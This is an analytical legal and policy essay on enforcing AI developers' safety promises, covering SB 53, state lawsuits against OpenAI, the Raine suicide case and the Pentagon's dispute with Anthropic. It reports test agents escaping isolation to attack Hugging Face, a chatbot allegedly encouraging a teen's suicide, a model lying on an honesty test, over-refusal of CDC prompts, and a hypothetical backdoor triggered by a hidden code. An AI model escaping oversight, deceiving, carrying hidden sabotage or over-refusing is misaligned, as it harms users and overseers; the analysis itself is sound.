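The first public test of SB 53 began within weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its main safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, explains that the framework calls for special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, meant to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities.

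The Midas Project argued that the rating alone triggered these safeguards and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards are needed only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It concluded from tests and expert judgment that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report it released with the model.

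OpenAI interprets the duty as depending on an ability that it admits it cannot measure definitively, so it relies on substitute tests. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for working autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. OpenAI's interpretation resolves such doubt in its own favor, whereas Anthropic's 2025 policy would have counted it against Anthropic, which had to show that a model was below a threshold.

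The wording seemed unambiguous to some outside readers, including Mowshowitz, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, and Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode. Gallagher adds that OpenAI said in the introduction to its safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

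A court would have to treat the two possible violations differently. If OpenAI were accused of failing to follow its framework, it would have to persuade the court that its reading of the framework was correct, because the statute has no good-faith exception for that violation. If it were accused of misleading the public about its compliance, a sincere and reasonable interpretation would be a defense, and the admission on page 29 would help OpenAI.

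The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny any investigation. In September, Not For Private Gain still described the violation only as something that "some have claimed" and mentioned no lawsuit or penalty. Calvin is one of the coalition's authors, so the coalition had good reason to report one.

Meanwhile, in May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for complying with SB 53 and the European code of practice, which changed the text that would be at issue in a future dispute. The coalition considers it a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework. The new document omits the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches the most dangerous level of capability, and it largely covers only models released outside the company. It also provides that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from third parties, whereas the older document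 commits it to working with them. According to Gallagher, Anthropic similarly published a thin compliance framework alongside its more detailed policy just before SB 53 took effect.

This is the clearest evidence so far that enforcement can make a developer promise less. However, the maneuver may not fully succeed. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Preparedness Framework fits that definition whatever OpenAI calls it. The attorney general could argue that OpenAI must follow both documents. OpenAI would answer that its legal duty covers only the one it published to comply with SB 53.

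### Who gains from an unclear promise

A company can benefit twice from an unclear promise. When the company publishes it, the public may assume the stricter meaning and trust the company more. The company can then adopt the looser meaning when keeping the promise becomes expensive.

Suppose the disputed safeguards cost $5 million per model, and a developer releases four models with high cyber capability, only one of which is also highly autonomous. The strict reading requires the safeguards for all four models, which would cost $20 million. The loose reading requires them only for the highly autonomous one, which saves the developer $15 million. If a court had a 40% chance of adopting the strict reading and imposed the maximum penalty of $1 million for each of the other three models, the expected penalty would be 0.4 × $3 million = $1.2 million. Transparency makes the developer's conduct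 easier to detect but doesn't settle which reading is correct, so the developer could follow the loose one openly and still expect to come out almost $14 million ahead.

Precise limits do not always help, because a company can leave itself room to argue about which models they cover, as xAI did. Gallagher reports that xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a particular honesty test. A week after publishing the framework, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

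Some ambiguity in developers' frameworks is honest. Nobody yet has a reliable test for some of the abilities these frameworks are meant to limit, and Anthropic adopted its stronger safeguards in May 2025 while still unsure whether they were necessary. Even so, an unclear promise should be interpreted against the developer, since only the developer could have written a clearer one. Courts often interpret unclear contract terms against the party that drafted them. SB 53 instructs courts to interpret the act liberally, but includes no rule for interpreting unclear frameworks against developers. Legislators could add one, and exempt developers that publish a clarification before they release the model.

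### Promises to two attorneys general

OpenAI has also made safety commitments to state attorneys general, who can enforce them. In October 2025 it restructured its business, which a nonprofit had controlled, into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. In return for the attorneys general of California and Delaware not objecting, it made what Not For Private Gain counts as 20 concessions. State attorneys general supervise charities and can ask a court to order a charity to act as well as to pay, whereas SB 53's penalty provision lets the California attorney general seek only a fine.

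Several of the concessions concern safety. On questions of safety and security, the corporation's directors may consider only its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, not the financial interests of stockholders. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require precautions, including halting a release. The corporation must report publicly every year on its progress toward the mission. The nonprofit must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it agrees to certain major changes, such as a change in the corporation's control or mission. Under SB 53, by contrast, a developer can explain a change up to 30 days after making it.

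The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested the delay of two models and had delayed others by asking for more information. The public does not know which models these were or what worried the committee.

Some of the concessions are easy to check. One required OpenAI to have, by late October 2026, a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI had not named one when the coalition published its review in September. The rule about directors' motives is much harder to enforce. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that it was supposed to be testing in isolation found a way to communicate, and around 700 took part in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that they did not need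 to stop it. The coalition classes the rule as "potentially noncompliant", but a bad safety decision does not prove that a director was thinking about profit. The attorneys general would need internal records to show that.

The attorneys general are better placed than the public to get those records. OpenAI's leaders must meet with them regularly, and California's attorney general may hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. The contract that defines the committee's powers is not public, and OpenAI has not said publicly which decisions it counts as matters of "safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell how much the attorneys general obtained. The attorneys general may also have other priorities or decide that a lawsuit is not worth the trouble. The coalition can do little more than publish its findings and urge them to act.

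## Lawsuits that turn OpenAI's published statements against it

The attorneys general of at least eleven states sued OpenAI between June and November 2026, mainly over what the company had told the public. They sued largely under consumer protection laws that prohibit businesses from misleading their customers. Families who blame ChatGPT for deaths have also sued, and the best known of their suits cites the Model Spec as evidence that OpenAI knowingly made ChatGPT more dangerous. All of these claims are allegations, and no verdict on them was known as of early December 2026.

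### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. Their *First Amended Complaint*, which Edelson PC filed in October 2025, alleges that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, drew him away from his family, gave him information about methods and offered to help write a suicide note. It also alleges that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence, but that nothing ended the conversations or alerted anyone.

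The complaint compares three versions of OpenAI's rules.

| Date | Document | Rule on self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Behavior guidelines | Refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts it |
| May 8, 2024 | First Model Spec | Do not encourage or enable it; help users feel heard and offer crisis resources; do not change or quit the conversation |
| February 12, 2025 | Revised Model Spec | Do not encourage or enable it; take extra care and try to prevent imminent harm; never change or quit the conversation |

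The 2025 revision also left self-harm off the list of disallowed content. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI replaced a clear refusal with conflicting rules, because a model that is not allowed to leave a conversation about suicide is more likely to end up encouraging it. They allege that OpenAI did this to keep people talking. The first change came five days before OpenAI launched GPT-4o, the model Adam used. After the 2025 revision, his use allegedly rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. ChatGPT still refused requests for copyrighted books outright, which the plaintiffs cite as proof that OpenAI knew how to build a firm refusal.

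Altman had said the Model Spec would help people tell a bug from a decision, and the Raines argue that this was a decision. That distinction could greatly increase what OpenAI owes, because California allows punitive damages for malice, which includes consciously disregarding other people's safety, but not for ordinary carelessness.

The documents support this account less well than the complaint implies. The plaintiffs read the 2022 guidelines as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the passage they reproduce covers content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, which a teenager who writes that he feels hopeless is not asking for. The complaint also gives two dates for the end of the refusal rule, May 2024 in most places and February 2025 in one. Adam's use jumped only after the later revision, and he might have written more just because he was getting worse.

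The plaintiffs describe the revisions as reprogramming, but OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec up to three months ahead of its models' behavior, so the February text may have had little effect by April. The plaintiffs will need training records to connect the text to the model's behavior. They may also have to show that a refusal would have been safer. A group of clinicians whose letter the complaint cites recommended that ChatGPT immediately say it is not human and cannot give the support needed, and direct the user to a trusted person or a crisis line. This recommendation differs from both rules.

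The complaint's evidence about testing is stronger. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 showed that GPT-4o had scored 100% on a test about self-harm instructions when asked single questions, but only 73.5% in longer conversations. The plaintiffs infer that OpenAI had relied almost entirely on single questions before launching GPT-4o, although it had built the model for long conversations. On the day they sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges.

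None of the family's seven claims requires a promise. Two rest on strict product liability. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn of dangers it knew or could have known about. Two more claims allege negligence in the design and warnings, which would help if the court decided, as the Hangzhou court did, that a chatbot is a service and not a product. The fifth claim alleges unfair business practices. The last two are for wrongful death and for the losses Adam could have claimed if he had lived.

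OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its answer to the suit, which NBC News reported in November 2025, the company blamed misuse of ChatGPT. It said its terms required minors to have a parent's consent and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm. It also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown signs of risk for years before he used it. The argument based on the terms is the weakest of these, since product makers generally have to plan for foreseeable misuse and OpenAI knew that teenagers used ChatGPT. The causation argument is more serious, because the family must prove that GPT-4o's defects were a substantial factor in the death.

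OpenAI has raised other defenses in a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports a dispute over whether the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects the company.

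### Breaking a rule and weakening it

The Raines make two accusations that are easy to confuse. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged Adam to harm himself, which the Model Spec prohibited both before and after February 2025. If so, the model broke a rule OpenAI had published. They also allege that OpenAI weakened its rules, which only the company could do.

Contract law covers neither a broken rule nor a weakened one unless the developer has agreed to follow its rules or keep them as they are. Product liability can cover both, but it gives customers no claim unless harm results. A broken rule helps show that the product fell short of the developer's own standard, and under strict liability, trying to meet that standard is no defense. A weakened rule helps show that a safer design was available, because the developer had already used it, and that the developer gave it up knowingly.

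Suppose a hospital chooses a model because its spec contains the rule "Never state a dose without checking the patient's recorded allergies." If the model breaks the rule and a patient has an allergic reaction, the patient may have a claim. If the developer instead changes "never" to "usually" and the hospital's nurses catch every mistake, the hospital has lost the protection it chose the model for but has nothing to sue over.

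Deception law might help the hospital, but only if the developer hid the change or kept advertising the old rule. OpenAI published both revisions at issue in the Raine case, so they are hard to call deceptive. A deception claim about the company's advertising would be easier to make, because parents are much more likely to see an advertisement than a change to the Model Spec.

### What the states call deceptive

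Florida's consumer protection law covers any statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to the consumer's detriment. The state does not need a contract with OpenAI, and it can object to statements made to the general public. Because nobody disputes that OpenAI wrote its own advertisements, Florida also avoids the problem that defeated the Hangzhou user, who could not show that a chatbot's words were the company's.

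Deception law applies only to statements that were misleading when the company made them. It covers a developer that misstates a fact to a hospital or states an intention it doesn't have. If the developer sincerely promises to keep a model snapshot running and later changes its mind, the hospital has to rely on contract law.

Florida sued OpenAI first, on June 1, 2026. Less than two weeks later, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reported that 42 attorneys general were investigating the company. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July. On August 3, the Attorneys General of Iowa and 14 other states (2026) wrote to Altman that OpenAI had let an experimental model loose without reasonable controls. Florida and Texas signed that letter, as did six of the eight states that sued together on October 14.

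| Plaintiff | Statements attacked | What the plaintiff alleges |
|---|---|---|
| Florida (June) | ChatGPT is safe, can handle complex tasks and goes through adequate safety testing | It often gives false or dangerous information, and OpenAI rushed its testing |
| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia (October) | ChatGPT is safe, including for children, and "trustworthy and reliable" | It has encouraged violence, suicide and delusions, and its safeguards are easy to evade |
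| Texas (October) | ChatGPT is safe | It often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children |
| California (November) | OpenAI tests experimental models under strict control and constant oversight | Agents escaped, and OpenAI missed or ignored the signs |

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) also bases a fraud claim on the advertising line "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". It alleges that the free version has no age check and that parental controls work only if families choose to link their accounts. OpenAI could reply that "helps" promises only some improvement. A court would have to consider what a parent would reasonably understand by "safe by default", and many parents would probably assume the protections were already on.

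Florida also claims that OpenAI falsely represents ChatGPT as having human characteristics when the chatbot uses "I" and emotional language. If a court accepted this claim, at least some of what a model says about itself would count as the company's own statement. That could make it easier to sue over a chatbot's false assurances, although it would not turn those assurances into binding promises.

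Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight October suits are separate but share lawyers and long identical passages. The states allege that OpenAI used its nonprofit status, the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app, and an unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research to create a false appearance of safety. Iowa adds a claim over the testing of autonomous agents. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* describes a similar consumer protection suit that, like Florida's, names both Altman and the company.

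California's suit, filed on November 16, concerns how OpenAI develops its models. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. According to the complaint, OpenAI deliberately omits or removes some safeguards during experiments, did not follow its own internal policies, and did not learn that it had lost control until Hugging Face reported the attack days later. The state also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

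The state's second claim, for public nuisance, concerns the danger to the public and does not depend on what OpenAI said. The complaint's title page cites unfair competition and nuisance laws, but not SB 53 or the promises OpenAI made to California during its restructuring.

OpenAI replied that it has improved safety since the summer, according to *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026). That could persuade a court that OpenAI needs less supervision from now on, but it does not answer the allegation that the company's earlier assurances were false.

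### Slogans, sincere plans and the 20% pledge

Courts usually excuse vague praise, which lawyers call puffery, because reasonable people don't rely on it. Florida quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission", which OpenAI can plausibly argue is an aspiration. California's claim is the best suited to deception law of the state claims because it rests on a statement that staff constantly watch experimental models, which describes what the company is doing and can be checked against records. But the complaint's opening paraphrases OpenAI's assurances, and the claim would be harder to win if OpenAI really wrote that it "aims to" monitor its tests.

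The pledge of computing power is harder to classify. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Florida alleges that the team received only 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, much of it on the oldest and worst chips, and that OpenAI then dissolved the team. The Raine complaint quotes Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, as writing after he resigned in May 2024 that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

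How much computing power a percentage pledge requires depends on the total it is measured against. If OpenAI had 100,000 chips when it made the pledge and a million later, giving the team 20,000 chips would meet the pledge of 20%, although they would make up only 2% of the new total. This would not excuse OpenAI if the figures in Florida's complaint are right, because the team lasted less than a year and the company's computing power is unlikely to have grown tenfold in that time. OpenAI could also argue that the four years do not end until July 2027, but that argument is weak too, because it dissolved the team the pledge was meant for.

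Even a clear breach would not prove deception. If OpenAI's leaders meant to provide the computing power in 2023 and later preferred to spend it on products, they broke a sincere promise. To win, a state would need evidence that they never intended to provide it, or that they kept citing the pledge to reassure people after giving up on it. An email from the month of the announcement could settle what they intended. Florida mentions the pledge only as background and leaves it off its list of deceptive statements. The eight states include it in the alleged façade, which makes more sense if the states can show that OpenAI still benefited from the pledge after abandoning it.

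The same reasoning applies to statements that were true at first. If a developer accurately writes on its website that an outside laboratory tests every model, and then cancels the laboratory's contract, the statement becomes false while customers are still reading it. The developer can comply with deception law by deleting the statement, even though customers have lost the testing.

### The FTC and the officials who enforce these laws

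The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It has long treated a company's violation of its own privacy policy as deception, even though most customers never negotiated or even read the policy.

An early FTC case shows how the agency can limit a company's later changes to its published policies. Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading program, told customers it would not share their personal information without consent. It then rented the information to marketers and rewrote its policy to allow this. The FTC alleged that the original statement had become false, and that it was unfair to apply the new policy to people who had given their information under the old one. Gateway settled in 2004 and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals.

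The FTC could try the same argument against a developer that sold annual subscriptions by advertising a safety rule and dropped the rule a month later. The comparison is weaker for free users, who can leave at any time, whereas Gateway's customers could not take back their information.

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order prohibiting further misstatements, and violating that order can lead to large fines. Facebook settled charges that it broke its privacy promises with such an order, which became final in 2012. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for allegedly violating the order. Such an order is the closest deception law comes to a binding promise, because the company can no longer escape it by editing a web page, though it still gives customers no right to sue.

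CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that it had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Subpoenas can get internal records that outsiders lack, though they are not accusations.

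State penalties can be larger than SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation, depending on how courts count violations. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation. The maximum would be $200,000 if a court counted each of 20 misleading advertisements as a violation, but $10 billion if it counted each of a million misled users. A developer can't predict how a judge will count, and that uncertainty may deter it more than a modest fine it could budget for.

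Officials also decide whether to sue and when to settle. A parent who trusted OpenAI's advertising cannot make Florida continue its case, whereas someone who was made a promise can insist, for any reason, that it be kept. An attorney general might drop the complaint about safety research in return for a payment and a new age check, even if the people who cared most about the research objected.

California lets private parties sue over unfair or deceptive practices if they have lost money or property. The Raines may qualify because Adam subscribed to ChatGPT Plus. Groups can sometimes qualify too, because California's highest court has accepted that money an organization spends to counter an unlawful practice can be a loss. In November 2026, four nonprofits used the same law to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief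 for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites attacks by AI agents that escaped human control. The nonprofits ask for a court order, which could change the companies' behavior when a payment might not.

### Better conduct or fewer promises

A company that risks a lawsuit over a public statement can make the statement true, leave it false and accept the risk, or stop making it. The cheapest option depends on what the statement is worth to the company, what it would cost to make it true, and the expected liability if it is false. Suppose a company has made a safety claim and a research pledge. Making each one true would cost $20 million, and the expected liability for each if false is $30 million, but parents will pay for the safety claim while few customers care about the research pledge.

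| Statement | Make it true (*V* − *C*) | Leave it false (*V* − *L*) | Drop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe for teenagers", worth $50 million | $30 million | $20 million | $0 |
| A pledge of safety research, worth $5 million | −$15 million | −$25 million | $0 |

The threat of a lawsuit makes the company keep its promise about teenagers and drop its promise about research. Without that threat, it would profit most by making both promises and breaking them. Deception law therefore works best on promises that help sell the product. It discourages costly promises that mainly benefit the public, unless the company values its reputation highly or another law requires the promise.

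Most of the state suits concern developers' assurances to parents and businesses that their products are safe. Developers will not stop making these claims, so they have a good reason to make them more accurate. California's suit is more likely to make companies say less. Few people choose a chatbot because its developer monitors experiments, and a lawyer could easily advise the developer to stop describing its test environments. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published less detailed safety frameworks for legal compliance alongside their fuller ones.

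A company gains less protection from staying silent in cases like Raine. The family's lawyers quoted documents that OpenAI had published, including the Model Spec, the GPT-5 system card and the blog post about long conversations. But plaintiffs can usually demand a company's internal rules and test results once they sue, so publishing less would mainly make it harder for them to realize they had a case. Companies can also be held liable for failing to warn about known dangers, and Florida lists failure to warn among the deceptive acts it alleges against OpenAI. None of this would penalize a developer for never promising to spend money on research.

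OpenAI has shown little sign so far of withdrawing the Model Spec in response to the lawsuits. It published a revision on October 29, 2026, fifteen days after the eight states sued and more than a year after the Raines did. The revision is weak evidence, because OpenAI also uses the document to guide training, and its lawyers may still persuade it to publish less detail.

Courts could reduce the incentive to stay quiet by distinguishing admissions of faults from assurances of safety. When OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards weaken in long conversations, it gave parents information they could act on. A judge deciding punitive damages should treat a company that promptly discloses a fault more leniently than one that conceals it. A company that advertises a protection it knows is unreliable does not deserve that leniency, even if it includes caveats in a system card that few parents will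 read.

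## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over who controls the model

In March 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, argued that Anthropic's power to shape its model Claude made the company a national security risk. This is nearly the opposite of the complaint from the states and families suing OpenAI, who say it controlled its models too little.

### Two limits and an ultimatum

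Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon later adopted Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its terms of use allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could choose and attack targets by itself. The Pentagon worked under these limits for two years. It granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

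That fall the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that Congress had not written surveillance law with AI in mind. Both reasons could lapse, the first as models improve and the second once Congress acts.

On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. That would have meant treating the company as essential to national security. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using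 Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company. He formally designated Anthropic on March 3. On March 4 Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Amodei, emailed him about the contract: "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic estimated that these measures, if left in force, would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. By that estimate, it stood to lose thousands of times more for keeping a limit than SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million for breaking a safety framework. The estimate includes the effect of the ban on business with contractors, which the government has since conceded had no basis in statute.

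### From a kill switch to a poisoned update

In a four-page memo, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation. He cited the company's refusal of the contract term, its statements to the press, and an occasion when one of its executives questioned a contractor's use of Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports that the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

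Anthropic answered that it could not interfere. Once it delivers a model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it cannot access, alter or shut down that copy, or read the prompts. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. Anthropic also cannot patch a model as it would ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before anyone uses it. The government produced no evidence to contradict this. Anthropic therefore had no technical means of enforcing the two limits, which existed only in the contract.

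The government then changed its argument. On March 17 Michael said under oath that Anthropic might well shut Claude off before or during an operation, but a week later he discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. The Pentagon's lawyers argued that "regardless of DoW's contractual rights", Anthropic could secretly train its next model to act on the company's moral views.

This is a better argument, because Anthropic does control training. It trains Claude to follow its published constitution, and the commercial version had already refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although Anthropic worked to fix the problem. The Pentagon feared that Anthropic would move its objections from the contract into the model's weights. Pentagon staff can decide whether to obey a restriction that is only in the contract, but one in the weights takes effect whatever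 they decide, perhaps in a situation nobody tested.

Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at the appeal hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas set the kill switch aside and raised a different worry, saying "The model is unpredictable." But a developer that cannot predict its model will also find it hard to plant precise sabotage in it. Every large language model is unpredictable, so this worry gives the Pentagon no reason to single out Anthropic.

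### Two rulings under two statutes

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Lin suspended the measures before her in March. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused in April to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military technology during a conflict. The two courts also reached opposite final rulings.

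| | California, August 27, 2026 | D.C. Circuit, September 25, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage and malicious functions, but also other ways to "manipulate" a product |
| Hostile motive | Needed | Not needed |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
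| Milder measures | No sign that Hegseth really considered any | A "clean break" was acceptable |
| Result | Anthropic won | The Pentagon won, 2–1 |

Lin held that the statute at issue covered covert attacks rather than open disagreement about terms. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and many suppliers could slip something harmful into an update. That left only the government's distrust of Anthropic, and Lin found no reason to think the company would commit sabotage. Her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

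In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas applied a broader statute from 2018. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and Katsas held that this could count as manipulating the product even if its intentions were noble. Anthropic cannot access a model after delivering it, but Katsas replied that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" and would need new versions, each shaped by Anthropic.

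The difference between the statutes explains much of the conflict, and the D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower one. But the courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints Katsas's reasoning that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and that the Pentagon acted only when negotiations broke down. Lin pointed out that the usage limits were as old as the campaigning. She also noted that if the Pentagon feared a poisoned model regardless of the contract's terms, signing would not have saved Anthropic. The Pentagon could fairly respond that a refusal is evidence of what a company may do later, but that is hard to reconcile with the optimism about a deal that Michael expressed the day after the designation.

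Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in the 2018 statute as covering only acts as deceptive as those listed alongside it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She did not think Congress meant the statute to cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Her reading seems safer, because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and under the majority's definition the Pentagon could plausibly call any of them a risk.

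Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words suggest that it had other threats in mind. Anthropic asked on October 13 for a rehearing by the same judges or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not ruled on the request by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018. Meanwhile, the designation under the 2018 statute remains in force.

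### A promise the customer does not believe

If Anthropic promised the Pentagon that its next model would help with every lawful operation, it could keep that promise only because it controls the model's training. The same control would let it plant a refusal that appears only in certain operations. The Pentagon treated this kind of control as a reason to exclude Anthropic, while the court in Hamm considered it grounds for holding a company responsible for its chatbot.

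By the government's account, no agreement signed by Anthropic would have given the Pentagon the confidence that Scanlon's principle requires. A larger penalty can deter a developer from breaking its word to save money, but it would not have helped much here. The Pentagon worried that Anthropic would act on principle, and a company willing to risk billions of dollars over two limits is hard to deter with fines. Still, Anthropic stated its objections openly and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which would be odd behavior for a company planning sabotage.

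Formally, the terms of use were a promise from the customer to Anthropic. That promise gave Anthropic the authority over the customer's conduct that Owens describes, and the Pentagon objected to a supplier having it. Michael reported that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders suggested the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but Michael described it as an "approval role" in military decisions.

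The surveillance limit protected Americans, but Anthropic had not promised it to them. Anthropic could have waived the limit for the Pentagon without asking them, as it had already done with most of its other restrictions. They still benefited when Anthropic refused to waive it. This creates a conflict, because the more confident the public can be that a developer will keep its limits, the more a customer who opposes those limits has to fear from the next version of the model.

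### What could reassure the Pentagon, and what it would cost the public

The Pentagon already had a fixed copy of the model that Anthropic could not reach, so Anthropic could not interfere in the middle of an operation. But a fixed copy becomes outdated. If the Pentagon takes two months to test each new model and replaces it every six months, it will always be using one that is between two and eight months old. Holding a copy also doesn't show the Pentagon what the developer trained into the model before delivery. The arrangement is worse for the public because the developer cannot see misuse or take the model back from a customer who breaks the limits on its use.

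The Pentagon could improve its contract terms at little expense by requiring Anthropic to list every kind of task it has trained a model to refuse, warrant that there are no others, and give notice before changing the list. These terms would deal with surprises that involve no deception, such as the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. They would do less against a dishonest supplier, because a deliberate failure can look like an ordinary mistake, and damages paid afterwards are little use to soldiers whose software failed. The terms need not weaken protections for the public, since the list of refusals can include the limits the public wants. By contrast, an "all lawful uses" clause leaves the public protected only by existing law, and outsiders may never learn how officials interpret that law in classified work.

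Independent inspection would address secret sabotage more directly, but testing the finished model would not be enough. Suppose a developer had trained a model to fail whenever a prompt contained a particular six-digit code. Testers who tried 100,000 prompts, each with a random code, would have only about a 10% chance of hitting the right one. Inspectors would also need to examine the training data and instructions and question the staff, and attestation could then confirm that the model in use was the one they had examined. Developers would have to expose trade secrets, and each release would take longer. The public would lose least from inspection, because inspectors can look for hidden restrictions while leaving the published ones in place. But inspectors who report only to the Pentagon would have no duty to tell anyone else if a published limit disappeared, so they should also report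 to Congress.

The Pentagon could instead take control of the model, either by training it further or by building its own from published weights. The original developer could then neither betray nor restrain the Pentagon. But the Pentagon would need expensive staff, and its model might fall behind the best commercial ones. Removing unwanted refusals could also damage safeguards it wanted to keep. The public would lose whatever protection the developer's limits gave. Hegseth's supporters would not count this as a loss, since he argued that elected leaders, not "unelected tech executives", should direct the armed forces. Anthropic itself accepts that the Pentagon makes military decisions. Hegseth's argument is persuasive for the conduct of a war, but less so for mass surveillance of Americans, who would need protection from their own government.

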